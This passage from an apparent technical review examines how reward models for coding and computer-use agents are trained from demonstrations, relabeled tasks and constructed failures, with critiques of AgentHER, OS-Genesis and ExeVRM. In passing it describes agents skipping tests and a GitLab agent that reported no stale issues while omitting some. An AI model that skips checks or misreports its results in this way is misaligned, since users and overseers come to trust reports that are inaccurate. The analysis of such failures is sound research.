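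They used two proxies for success. One is whether the project merged the pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that contained the segment's work. This is crude, because every segment behind a merged request counts as a success, even if someone later rewrote its code. The other proxy is code survival:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment that remain in the merged change}}{\text{lines that the segment added or modified}}$$

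If an agent writes 100 lines and 80 of them reach the merged version, survival is 0.8. Survival doesn't always reflect quality, because people can miss bad code or drop good code when plans change.

Only 6% of the segments had a merge label and 4% had a survival label. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model annotate segments using 24 rubrics. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request, nine describe the user's reaction, and two describe infrastructure problems. o3 could read the user's next message but not the outcome. Wang and colleagues then trained a critic with 4 billion parameters to predict both the rubrics and the chance of success.

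The critic's training data included 4,266 segments of real use with survival labels and 4,238 attempts at SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks with unit tests. About half of its outcome labels therefore came from an environment checker.

The main test used eight attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The selection results in the table cover the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. Early stopping means accepting the first attempt that scores above 0.5, with a limit of eight attempts. AUC is the probability that the critic scores a random success above a random failure. Success here is judged by whether the code survived in real use.

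| Critic's training data | AUC in real use | Best-of-8 success | Early-stopping gain | Attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% | 0 | 8 |
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.45 | 45.6% | +12.9 points | 5.12 |
| Real use added, no rubrics | 0.65 | 63.6% | +19.1 points | 1.76 |
| Real use and rubrics | 0.69 | 73.8% | +17.7 points | 1.35 |

The critic trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than chance in real use, and worse than chance at selecting attempts on SWE-bench. A developer with unit tests for practice tasks therefore can't assume that a scorer trained on those tasks will work for users' requests.

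The best critic gained 15.9 points on tasks where the choice of attempt made a difference, which is about 4.7 points averaged over all 500 tasks. When choosing among four attempts drawn from both agents, the gain was 14.8 points, but it fell to 3.9 when all four came from Sonnet and 2.6 when all four came from Opus. Some of the critic's success may therefore come from telling the two agents apart, which would not help a developer who runs only one. Rubrics made the critic more dependable across agents, since without them it gained 7.0 points on Sonnet but lost 8.1 on Opus.

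The early-stopping results are harder to interpret. At 1.35 attempts per task, the critic rejects about 0.35 attempts per task, so at least half of its rejections would have to turn a failure into a success to produce the reported gain. A random attempt at these tasks succeeds 58% of the time, so very few rejections can be wrong. The benchmark-only critic also shows a gain of 12.9 points with early stopping, although its best-of-8 choices were worse than random. The best-of-n results probably better show how well these critics judge attempts.

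The method of converting the survival score into a training label also affects performance. The best critic was trained on labels that marked a segment as a success only if all of its code survived. When Wang and colleagues instead trained a critic to predict the exact fraction of code that survived, best-of-8 success fell to 45.6%.

The rubrics predicted success much better on benchmarks than in real use. On SWE-bench, attempts flagged as incomplete succeeded 21 points less often than others. In real use, flagged attempts did about as well as others, and segments where the agent kept repeating a failed action did 6 points better than the rest. Users may repair such faults before the code is merged, or the proxies may be too noisy to reveal them. A user's request to undo the work was more informative and was associated with a 13-point drop in success.

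Survival labels can also be used to select demonstrations for training an agent. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments chosen in different ways. The model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench before this training, 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% with segments selected using the critic, and 50.4% with segments whose code had survived completely. The gain from using the critic is only six tasks out of 500 over the original model, which could be chance. When real outcomes are available, selecting segments by them seems to work better than using a model trained to predict them.

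### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes an optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace this with a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the normalised, discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under reward $r$. For every demonstrator $k$ with policy $\pi_k$, the reward must satisfy

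$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \leq \epsilon_k$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the largest shortfall that the developer thinks possible. The rewards that satisfy all of these constraints make up the feasible reward set. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow.

Suppose one person nearly always presses the correct button of two, while many others always press the wrong one. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common method that looks for rewards under which the observed behaviour is likely, can rate the wrong button higher because people press it more often. In the feasible-set method, the poor demonstrators have $\epsilon_k = 1$, which rules out no rewards, while the good demonstrator has a small $\epsilon_k$, which rules out any reward that clearly favours the wrong button.

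A learner can recover a good reward even when no demonstrator is good overall, provided that the demonstrators' combined constraints rule out the misleading rewards. Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Under the learned reward, the truly best policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With the maximum-entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

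Kim and colleagues' other experiment is closer to the work agents do. A language model reads an arithmetic question and the chain of one to five tool calls that answers it, using tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the other four, but still gives the correct numbers. Training fits a reward that separates the demonstrators as widely as possible from a worse baseline, which Kim and colleagues made by replacing every tool call in the correct trace with "unknown".

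In the next test, the model scored a correct trace above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time after training on one demonstrator and 75.2% after training on all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

The baseline makes this a weak test of what the method could do with real failures. No training trace contains a real tool in the wrong place, so a model could separate the demonstrators from the baseline just by penalising the word "unknown". That rule doesn't help in the test, where both traces name real tools. The model evidently learned more than that rule, but it still scored the wrong trace higher about a quarter of the time. It might have learned more from baseline traces with plausible wrong tools.

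The method also needs a value of $\epsilon_k$ for every demonstrator. Too small a value can exclude the true reward, and too large a value excludes few candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, but a developer without a checker may know the outcomes of only a few attempts. AgentNet's review grades would not substitute for known outcomes, because they don't measure how well the annotator did the task.

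## Writing the task after the trajectory exists

If a developer can't confirm that an agent completed its assigned task, they can look for a different task that it did complete. For example, if an agent was supposed to order a blue kettle but ordered a red one, its trajectory is still a good demonstration of how to order a red kettle.

In hindsight relabeling, which ARMAP used, a language model writes a new instruction $\hat{x}$ to fit a finished trajectory $\tau$. A filter, usually another prompted model, then accepts or rejects the pair $(\hat{x}, \tau)$, and the developer stores each accepted pair as a success.

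Reverse task synthesis starts without any task:

1. A program or an agent explores an interface and records what each action does.
2. A language model writes tasks that the exploration suggests are possible.
3. An agent attempts each task, which produces a new trajectory.
4. A judge scores the new trajectory.

In hindsight relabeling, a trajectory paired with its new instruction is a success as long as the instruction accurately describes what the agent did. In reverse task synthesis, the agent can fail at the task it receives, so the developer still needs a way to tell successes from failures.

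### From hindsight experience replay to BAGEL

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay in 2017 for reinforcement learning with goals that an agent rarely reaches. If the agent aims for one state and ends in another, the method stores the attempt as a success at reaching the final state. Goals in the original version were observations from the environment, as Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024) explain in *BAGEL*, so the new goal was guaranteed to be correct. When the goal is an instruction in words, a model has to infer it and can get it wrong.

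*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) avoided this problem on reasoning questions by using only two instructions. If a model answered wrongly after the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", a script changed "correct" to "wrong". The new instruction always fits the model's answer, but the method needs a way to check that answer against the right one.

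BAGEL writes free-form instructions without a checker. It uses different prompts to have a single language model, PaLM 2, explore without an instruction, write an instruction for the resulting trajectory, and then attempt that instruction from the start. It repeats this for up to five rounds, until a filter accepts the instruction and trajectory. Aimless clicking seldom matches anything a person would ask for, but each round moves the trajectory towards something the model can both describe and carry out.

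Murty and colleagues put the resulting demonstrations in an agent's prompt and tested it on ten hard tasks from MiniWoB++, a set of small web interfaces such as date pickers and flight forms. The average score was 46.8 without demonstrations, 53.0 with trajectories labelled once, and 61.0 with repeated rounds. Removing the incorrect demonstrations by hand added another 7 points, so the wrong pairs that passed the filter had been lowering the score.

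On ToolQA, by contrast, where agents answer questions using databases and other tools, Murty and colleagues shuffled the instructions among the demonstrations in the prompt, and the score fell only from 42.2 to 41.4. An agent can evidently learn how a tool works from a demonstration with the wrong instruction. Such a pair is much less useful for a reward model, which has to judge whether the trajectory matches the instruction.

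### Exploring before writing the task

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, introduced reverse task synthesis under that name. A rule-based program clicks, types and scrolls through Android apps and websites, and GPT-4o supplies text for the input fields. Each action gives a triplet of the screen before, the action, and the screen after. GPT-4o describes the triplet as a low-level task, then proposes a high-level task that could include it:

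$$\langle s_{\text{pre}}, a, s_{\text{post}} \rangle \;\rightarrow\; x_{\text{low}} \;\rightarrow\; x_{\text{high}}$$

For example, if a click opens a menu, the low-level task might be "click the dropdown to display options" and the high-level task "configure application settings". GPT-4o then attempts the high-level task, and this attempt becomes the training trajectory.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 of these trajectories and tested it on 112 tasks from AndroidWorld, which runs real apps in a phone simulator. It succeeded on 17.41% of them. The same model succeeded on 9.82% when trained instead on 1,500 trajectories for tasks that GPT-4o had invented from opening screens and examples. The gap is only eight or nine tasks, but OS-Genesis trajectories also gave better results with two other models.

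Sun and colleagues call the last part of their pipeline a "trajectory reward model", but in the terms used here it is a prompted judge. GPT-4o reads the list of low-level steps and the last three screenshots, and gives a score from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence. It learned nothing from demonstrations for this purpose. The score $R_i$ determines how often the agent's training uses trajectory $i$:

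$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{R_i}{\sum_k R_k}$$

A trajectory with a score of 1 therefore still appears a fifth as often as one with a score of 5. The judge ranked attempts in a similar order to human annotators, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Like Xiaomi's agreement figure, this correlation doesn't show what share of the attempts a developer would keep are failures.

Tasks that a model infers from a single action often assume things that aren't there, such as an option the site doesn't offer. *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that 49.2% of attempts at such tasks failed, according to GPT-4.1. SynthAgent therefore revises a task during the attempt if the task mentions something missing, lacks a necessary detail, or leaves the agent stuck. Afterwards, a language model deletes or reorders steps that don't fit the final version of the task.

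GPT-4.1 judged 73.8% of the trajectories complete before this clean-up and 96.5% after it. The clean-up edits only the record, so the agents completed no more tasks than before. Some of the increase may come from making real successes easier to recognise. But if an agent put the wrong item in a basket and the model deleted that step, the record would show a correct order that the agent never placed. Deleting detours may help an agent that learns by imitation, but a reward model trained on the edited records would learn to judge trajectories that no agent produced.

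Wang, Hao and Yang (2026) argue in *SynWeaver* that fitting the task to the trajectory also produces tasks worded as step-by-step procedures instead of natural requests. SynWeaver maps each website before proposing tasks, and edits the task and the steps together when they conflict. An agent trained on its data succeeded on 19.9% of 226 WebArena tasks, compared with 16.8% for SynthAgent's data and 15.9% for OS-Genesis's. The lead over SynthAgent is seven tasks.

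SynWeaver's data would need further checking before a reward model could use it. About 75% of its attempts succeeded, but after repairs to the records it kept 99.5% of the trajectories. Its final checks require an explicit finishing action, a limited number of steps and no pointless repetition, but they don't test whether the website ended up in the right state.

### How accurate are AgentHER's labels?

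Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies hindsight relabeling to failed attempts and defines what makes a new task valid. An instruction $\hat{x}$ is valid for a trajectory $\tau$ if:

- the observations in $\tau$ support every factual claim that $\hat{x}$ implies, and
- two language-model judges each have confidence of at least $\theta$ that $\tau$ is a successful demonstration of $\hat{x}$.

AgentHER writes new tasks to match what GPT-3.5 achieved in failed attempts. It discards attempts with serious errors or no useful results, and lists what each of the others achieved. GPT-4o-mini uses the list to write a new task and states its confidence in it. Qwen2.5-72B then checks the task against the full trajectory. If the task doesn't pass, GPT-4o-mini can try again, up to three times in all. AgentHER found new tasks for 2,144 of 3,000 failed WebArena attempts.

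The judges are less independent than the definition suggests, because GPT-4o-mini rates tasks that it wrote. The published algorithm also has a fallback that can accept a task on GPT-4o-mini's rating alone if that rating reaches 80% of the usual threshold.

Three human annotators checked samples of the accepted pairs and rated 97.1% of 137 valid on WebArena and 96.0% of 132 valid on ToolBench, a set of tasks that use online tools. Four errors in 137 are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 7%. The measured error rate on WebArena was 5.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge and 15.0% with no confidence threshold, so the filtering helps. *ANCHOR* also checks trajectories against task descriptions written afterwards, but reports a lower figure, with people agreeing with its verifier on 87 of 100 trajectories. Most of the disagreements were minor, borderline cases.

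Ding used the relabeled data to train policies, not reward models. Adding relabeled failures to the successes raised the success rate by 7.6 to 8.7 points on 200 held-out WebArena tasks, depending on the model, and by 7.6 to 11.4 points on ToolBench. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, went from 17.8% to 26.5% on WebArena.

However, the same model reached 20.4% when the failed attempts had random instructions. This was better than leaving the failures out, presumably because the trajectories still show how the websites work. As with BAGEL's shuffled demonstrations, a better policy is weak evidence that the labels are good enough for a reward model, because a reward model trained on random instructions paired with trajectories labeled as successes would learn to ignore the instruction.

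### Three ways to mislabel a purchase

Suppose a shopper asks for waterproof hiking boots in size 42 for under $80. The agent searches for "hiking boots", opens the first result, chooses size 42 and pays $74. The boots are listed as water-resistant, so the agent has failed. An accurate new instruction would be "Buy water-resistant hiking boots in size 42 for under $80."

A language model might instead write "Buy hiking boots," which is true but too vague. If the developer then constructs a failure by changing the size to 40, the altered purchase still fulfils the instruction. The pair trains the reward model to prefer one valid purchase to another, although nothing in the instruction supports that preference. After many such pairs, the reward model may learn to rely on signs that someone altered the trajectory.

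Another possible task is "Search for hiking boots, open the first result, select size 42 and pay $74." This also matches the trajectory, but it is too specific. Nearly every phrase corresponds to an action, so the reward model can score the trajectory by counting matches. In a real shopper's request, few phrases correspond to actions. The model might also give a low score to an agent that found the same boots through a category menu.

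The most harmful version is "Buy the cheapest waterproof hiking boots in size 42." The boots aren't waterproof, and the agent never compared prices. They might be the cheapest, but the trajectory doesn't show that. A reward model trained on this pair learns that buying something is enough, and it will tend to produce false positives whenever a user asks for the cheapest, the newest or the best.

Both worked examples in Ding's paper seem to contain this kind of error, although both judges accepted them. In one, the new task asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu. The judges reasoned that the agent found one rated at least 4.5, but that doesn't rule out a higher-rated one.

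In the other example, the original task was to list a user's open GitLab issues that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them down to 8 recent ones, and reported that none was stale, though the other three probably were. The new task was to list all the open issues with their labels and dates. The judges accepted it because the 11 issues had appeared in the agent's observations, but the agent's final answer mentioned only 8 and listed none of them. A reward model trained on this pair would learn that an agent can succeed by seeing the information without reporting it.

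### When a small error rate does serious damage

The effect of wrong labels depends on which failures they hide. With perfect labels, the best possible score is $\log p_+ - \log p_-$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the trajectory among successes and constructed failures. Suppose that for instruction $x$ a share $e$ of the supposed successes really failed, and that these hidden failures follow a distribution $q$. The best possible score becomes

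$$R(x, \tau) = \log \frac{(1-e)\,p_+(\tau \mid x) + e\,q(\tau \mid x)}{p_-(\tau \mid x)}$$

If the hidden failures have the same distribution as the constructed ones, then $q = p_-$ and the score simplifies to $\log\left[(1-e)\,p_+/p_- + e\right]$. The score still increases with $p_+/p_-$, so the reward model ranks trajectories in the same order as it would with perfect labels.

The outcome is much worse if relabeling marks as successes a kind of failure that the developer rarely constructs. Suppose that, when the instruction asks for the cheapest product, the agent buys the first result without comparing prices in 30% of the trajectories labeled as successes but only 5% of the constructed failures. The score for such a purchase is $\log(0.30/0.05) = \log 6$, which corresponds to an 86% probability of success. If a tenth of the instructions are like this and the other labels are correct,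 the labels are still 97% accurate overall.

At that rate, a random check of 137 pairs would find about four errors, too few to show whether they share a cause. A developer would learn more by checking extra pairs whose instructions contain words such as "cheapest", "best" or "all".

Direct evidence of how label errors affect a reward model is hard to find. ARMAP trained reward models on relabeled attempts, and AgentHER measured the accuracy of relabeled tasks, but measuring the effect requires doing both in one experiment. Work on robots and other instruction-following agents comes closer. *CounterAlign* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an instruction matches a robot's actions, using mismatched instructions as negative examples. It excludes mismatched instructions that are too similar to the original, because they may still describe the actions correctly and would add label noise.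 *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) generates reward signals from relabeled instructions and uses rule-based instructions and a validation step to maintain their quality.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another robotics paper, describes a step that could help with reward models for software agents. When most attempts at an instruction fail, the method picks a failed attempt, writes a new instruction that describes what it did, and scores every attempt in the group against that instruction. Attempts that did something else become real failures at the new task, so the developer doesn't have to construct any. The method still needs a reliable way to score the attempts, which the developer may not have.

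### The tasks that relabeling leaves out

Even perfectly accurate relabeling gives an unrepresentative set of tasks. The probability that a task enters the data is

$$p(\hat{x}) = \sum_{\tau} p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)\, p_{\text{label}}(\hat{x} \mid \tau)$$

where $p_{\text{agent}}$ describes what the agent tends to do and $p_{\text{label}}$ describes how the language model tends to word it. As with ARMAP, tasks that the agent never completes are missing, and what users want doesn't appear in the formula at all. In BAGEL's data, for example, every flight booking was for December, while the test tasks covered the year more evenly.

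New tasks also tend to drop the condition that made the original one hard. In AgentHER's example, the new task no longer requires the restaurant to have a Michelin star or be open after 9 pm on Sundays. Such data contain many trajectories that meet easy conditions and few that meet difficult ones, so a reward model trained on them may do worst on hard tasks, where the agent's success is most in doubt.

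The filters also remove some kinds of behaviour more than others. AgentHER accepted 78.4% of ordinary failed WebArena attempts, but only 21.5% of those in which the agent repeated one action three or more times. Rejecting most of these repetitive attempts is sensible for training a policy, but it leaves a reward model with few examples of recovery, as human recordings also do.

When Ding repeated the procedure with improved agents, the share of failures that AgentHER could relabel fell from 71.5% to 68.4% and then to 66.0%. Ding attributes the decline to more capable agents failing in ways that are harder to relabel.

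Relabeling can, however, make a dataset more varied than successes alone. The relabeled tasks covered 14 of 18 topic clusters, compared with 11 for the original successes, and the additions included comparing products within a price range. But there were 2,144 relabeled tasks and only 500 original successes, so the larger set would probably have covered more topics anyway, and topic coverage is weak evidence of difficulty.

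Reverse task synthesis has a milder version of the same problem, because the tasks come from what an interface visibly offers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 500 tasks written by people, and found that agents learned less from the resulting data than from an equal amount of OS-Genesis data. One explanation they give is that tasks written in advance don't always fit the current state of the app, but real requests won't always fit it either.

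The wording of the instructions is harder to assess. OS-Genesis's instructions for mobile apps average 18.0 words and human-written ones average 18.7, but instructions of similar length can differ in content. For questions about scientific papers, BAGEL's tasks required general descriptions, while the test questions required specific numbers. The agent answered none of the test questions correctly, with or without BAGEL's demonstrations.

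Some methods relabel parts of a trajectory, which skews the data towards short tasks. In *Learn-by-interact*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2025) write instructions for every continuous stretch of an attempt. An attempt with $n$ actions has $n(n+1)/2$ such stretches, so one with 20 actions has 210, half of which have six actions or fewer. They remove duplicates and reject pairs of instructions and stretches that either of two language models rates unsuitable, which cuts the number of examples by 40% to 75%, depending on the benchmark.

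The method works well for training policies. Codestral-22B reached 24.2% on WebArena with this data and 10.2% with data from the same process without relabeling. But a reward model has to judge whole attempts, and a short stretch may begin after the agent has signed in or found the right product. Training on many such stretches does little to train the model to detect an early mistake that spoiled a long attempt.

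Relabeling also changes the proportion of successes. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), which builds a written knowledge base for agents, relabeling raised the share of successful trajectories from half to about two-thirds. A reward model trained on such a mixture to predict the probability of success would tend to overestimate how often the agent succeeds at the tasks users give it.

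## Constructing failures to set against the successes

Once each success has an instruction that fits it, developers still need failures. They can edit the actions in a success, pair a success with the wrong instruction, record random actions, sample alternative actions from other models, or collect the learner's own attempts. Someone or something must judge whether the learner's attempts succeeded. The other methods produce constructed failures, which developers label as failures without observing an actual failure.

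Take the instruction "Move Tuesday's budget review to Thursday at 3 pm and invite Dana." In the demonstration, a person opens the event, changes the date and time, adds Dana as a guest and clicks Save. Every method can turn this into a real failure, and every method can also label a success as a failure:

| Method | A real failure | A success labeled as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an action | The agent sets the time to 4 pm | The agent skips Save, but the calendar saves changes automatically |
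| Change the instruction | "Move Tuesday's budget review to Friday at 3 pm and invite Dana" | "Find a later day for Tuesday's budget review" |
| Record random actions | The program opens the settings and switches to month view | The same clicks, paired with "Show me the whole month" |
| Sample another model's action | The model opens Wednesday's budget meeting | The model drags the review to Thursday instead of opening it |
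| Collect the learner's attempts | The agent creates a second review on Thursday and leaves the first in place | The agent does the task from the command line, and a judge that sees only screenshots rejects it |

### Editing a success

ARMAP had a language model edit its trajectories, but applying fixed rules takes less compute. *UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrupts phone trajectories by stopping them early, replacing a stretch with actions from another task in the same app, or adding needless steps at the end. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to make about 150,000 wrong actions from demonstrations, such as typing text before clicking on the input field, clicking on the wrong element, or declaring the task finished too soon.

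Rules cover only the mistakes that someone thought to write down, and errors in carrying out an action are easier to write down than bad decisions. Hu and colleagues found that such errors make up 71.2% of the root causes in GUI-Reflection, a phone dataset with injected errors, a much larger share than in the real failures they examined. In one real failure, an agent created events in the wrong calendar application. A rule that changes times or misplaces clicks would never produce this failure, because an agent can fill in every field correctly and still use the wrong application.

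A language model can write more varied mistakes, but each one takes a model call. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), which studies agents that do household tasks, prompts a model to rewrite trajectories with errors that an agent is likely to make, such as confusing two objects of the same kind or completing only part of the instruction. The prompt also specifies that the agent in the rewritten trajectory must believe it is doing the right thing, because a reward model could otherwise spot the failures by their doubtful tone.

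Editing can also leave contradictions in the record. If a developer changes 3 pm to 4 pm in an action but keeps the later screenshots, the screenshots will still show 3 pm. A reward model could learn to look for such contradictions, which real failures don't contain. Running the edited action gives accurate screenshots but requires an environment that the developer can reset. The developer could instead edit only what the agent tells the user. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, does this to some of the best-scoring attempts by tool-using agents and leaves the tool calls and their outputs unchanged. In the calendar task, the edited record could show the agent moving the review correctly and then reporting the wrong time.

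Some edits don't cause a failure. Wu and colleagues replace the screen after a correct step with a similar one from another trajectory, then treat every action except "back" as wrong. But an agent on an unexpected screen can often recover by closing a dialog or using a menu. Developers also disagree about what counts as failure. Xiao and colleagues label a trajectory with needless steps at the end as a failure because the agent didn't notice that it had finished. *ProgRM* (2025) makes failures from mismatched instructions and random walks, but it creates extra successes by adding actions that have no effect. A reward model trained on both datasets could receive opposite labels for the same behaviour.

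### Changing the instruction, or acting at random

Pairing a trajectory with another task's instruction takes almost no effort and leaves no contradictions in the record, because the trajectory is unchanged. But a random pairing is usually too easy to reject. If the instruction is to find a pizza recipe, a reward model can reject a recording of a calendar task from the open application alone. *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026), a reward system for phone agents, classes mismatches between tasks as only moderately difficult. Its hard negatives are actions that look plausible on the screen but break a rule.

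A language model can write an instruction that differs only slightly from the demonstrated task, such as asking for Friday instead of Thursday, but this increases the risk that the trajectory fulfils the instruction after all. Even when the instruction and trajectory truly don't match, the pair shows only one kind of failure, doing the wrong task competently. The person in the recording doesn't get stuck, give up halfway or delete something by accident, so a reward model whose only examples of failure are mismatches is unlikely to learn to detect these mistakes.

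Collecting random walks takes only time in the environment. They show aimless behaviour, which might help a reward model reject a very weak agent's attempts, but a capable agent rarely fails by clicking at random. When the instruction is specific, a success is unlikely to be mislabeled as a failure, since random clicks will almost never, for example, move the right meeting to the right time.

### Sampling other models' actions

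A developer can also show another model the screens from a demonstration and ask it for the next action at each step. Xiao and colleagues label the action correct if it has the same type as the demonstrator's, targets the same element and enters text with the same meaning, and wrong otherwise. Each sample takes one model call, and the action doesn't have to be carried out. Web-Shepherd's training data also includes rejected actions.

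The sampled mistakes are ones a model really makes, but they all start from screens the demonstrator reached. They are more useful for a process reward than an outcome reward, because a wrong action doesn't show whether the agent would have recovered and finished the task.

Matching against a single demonstration makes this method especially prone to mislabeling. Dragging the budget review to Thursday fails the test because it doesn't match the demonstrated click. If 1% of the successes in the training data and 4% of the supposed failures drag the event, and there are equal numbers of each, the ideal score for a drag is $\log(0.01/0.04)$. This corresponds to a 20% probability of success, even if dragging always works. If no demonstrator drags the event, nothing offsets the wrong labels, and the ideal score falls without limit.

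A common way of finding difficult negatives can concentrate these errors. Xiao and colleagues train a first reward model, then look for supposed failures that it accepts and add them to the training data. Suppose that 5% of the supposed failures are valid alternatives, and that the first model accepts 80% of these and 10% of the real failures. The share of valid alternatives among the "hard negatives" is then

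$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30$$

The first model was right about these examples, and the second round of training teaches it to be wrong.

Letting the agent continue from a doubtful action can keep some valid alternatives from being labeled as mistakes. For each step of a failed attempt, Xiao and colleagues sample five continuations and label the step as correct if any of them completes the task. In the calendar task, an agent that had dragged the review to Thursday could go on to set the time and invite Dana. This method requires a working environment and a way to judge every continuation. Xiao and colleagues use their own reward model as the judge, so its errors can end up in the labels. The method also labels a real mistake as correct if the agent later repairs it.

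### The learner's own attempts

The learner's attempts contain the mistakes that its reward model will have to catch, including bad decisions such as using the wrong calendar. The difficulty is deciding which attempts failed. A developer who labels them all as failures will mislabel the successes, which become more common as the learner improves.

Labeling trajectories by hand is slow. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) spent about 800 hours labeling 1,019 computer-use trajectories, or 47 minutes each. Three people judged every trajectory, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. To label a much larger training set, Sun and colleagues used several judge models and kept the roughly 85% of trajectories on which the models largely agreed. This takes far less human time, but it removes ambiguous cases, which are often the most useful for training a reward model. The judge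 models also tend to make the same mistake of accepting tasks that the agent didn't finish, and when they all do so, the failure enters the data as a success.

### How ExeVRM was built

In March 2026, Song and colleagues presented ExeVRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that judges videos of computer use. It receives the instruction and one screenshot per step, but not the agent's actions or reasoning. It can therefore score a person, an agent that clicks or an agent that writes code, as long as the result appears on the screen.

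Its dataset has about 53,000 examples from three sources. One source is OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with environment checkers, and the examples from it are attempts by 30 agents.

| Source | Examples | Successes | Where the failures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | 23,000 | 50% | Constructed |
| ScaleCUA | 7,000 | 50% | Constructed |
| OSWorld | 23,000 | 32% | Agents' attempts that a checker rejected |

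If these totals include the constructed failures, the dataset has about 15,000 of them and nearly 16,000 real failures. ExeVRM's results therefore depend partly on checkers and don't show what demonstrations alone could achieve.

Song and colleagues call their way of constructing failures adversarial instruction translation:

1. They take a stretch of a successful trajectory.
2. GPT-5.2 writes an instruction that would make sense on the same screens but that this stretch doesn't fulfil.
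3. GPT-5.2 explains the mismatch and names the step at which it first becomes evident.
4. People check the results and keep only the good ones.

In the calendar task, GPT-5.2 might write an instruction to move the review to Friday. The recording fits that instruction until the person selects Thursday, so GPT-5.2 should identify that step as the mismatch. ExeVRM learns from these labels to predict whether and when a trajectory went wrong. On 200 test examples with annotated time ranges, its predictions overlapped with the annotations more than those of the other models compared.

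Hu and colleagues found that real errors often surface many steps after the action that caused them. The mismatched recording has no such earlier cause, because nobody made a mistake in it. A reward model trained to find the first visible mismatch may therefore flag the step where an error surfaces and miss the step that caused it.

In an audit, people approved every constructed failure in a "selected subset". This is encouraging, but people had already removed the poor examples. If an audit of 100 examples found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. The audit also seems to have checked whether the instruction and the video disagreed, not whether an agent would ever fail that way.

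### ExeVRM's accuracy on recordings and on agents' attempts

ExeVRM judged 84.7% of 789 test examples correctly, compared with 80.3% for ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro, the best of the prompted judges. Half of the examples were successes. The failures in the rows for recordings are constructed as in training, while those in the row for agents' attempts are real.

| Test examples | ExeVRM | Same model before training | Seed-2.0 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
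|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' attempts, Ubuntu | 82.5 | 71.4 | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Human recordings, Ubuntu | 84.0 | 69.0 | 77.2 | 64.5 |
| Recordings, Mac and Windows | 89.0 | 66.5 | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| Recordings, Android | 83.5 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 74.0 |
| All | 84.7 | 67.7 | 80.3 | 72.8 |

ExeVRM leads Seed-2.0 Pro by 8 points on Mac and Windows, where the failures are constructed, but trails it by 2.6 points on agents' attempts. Training added 22.5 points on Mac and Windows but only 11.1 on agents' attempts. For the smaller 4-billion-parameter version, the gains were 15.5 and 1.6 points. A developer who tested only on constructed failures would therefore have greatly overestimated how much training helped with real agents.

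On Mac and Windows, the published precision and recall imply that ExeVRM accepted 94 of 100 successes and 16 of 100 constructed failures, while Seed-2.0 Pro accepted 74 successes and 12 constructed failures. ExeVRM was slightly worse at rejecting constructed failures, so its whole lead came from accepting more demonstrations and does not seem to come from having learned to recognise its own kind of constructed failure. On Android it accepted 28% of the constructed failures, against 15% for Seed-2.0 Pro.

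The ranking reverses on agents' attempts. ExeVRM accepted 77.7% of the real successes, compared with 85.1% for Seed-2.0 Pro, while the two models accepted about the same share of the failures. ExeVRM may have learned that successes look like smooth human recordings. Song and colleagues report that it can mistake exploration for failure, such as when an agent clicks several wrong spreadsheet cells before finding the right one. The constructed failures don't correct this, because the recordings they are made from are just as smooth.

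People wrote AgentNet's original instructions and GPT-5.2 wrote the mismatched ones, so a model could also have gained some accuracy on the recordings by telling the two writing styles apart. This would not help on agents' attempts, where successes and failures share the same instructions.

Some of the test labels may also be wrong. A checker judged the agents' attempts, but the test counts every demonstration as a success. If the annotator missed a condition and Seed-2.0 Pro rejects the recording, the rejection counts as an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 82.8% of the agents' successes but only 37.0% of the human demonstrations on Ubuntu, and most of those demonstrations are unlikely to have failed. Perhaps many of them end before the screen clearly shows success, and ExeVRM learned in training to accept them anyway.

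The 2.6-point deficit could also be due to chance. It amounts to about five of roughly 190 attempts on only ten tasks, so one unusual task could account for it. This is too little data to show that Seed-2.0 Pro is the better judge of agents, but ExeVRM's clear lead on recordings doesn't carry over to agents.

### Did the training and test tasks overlap?

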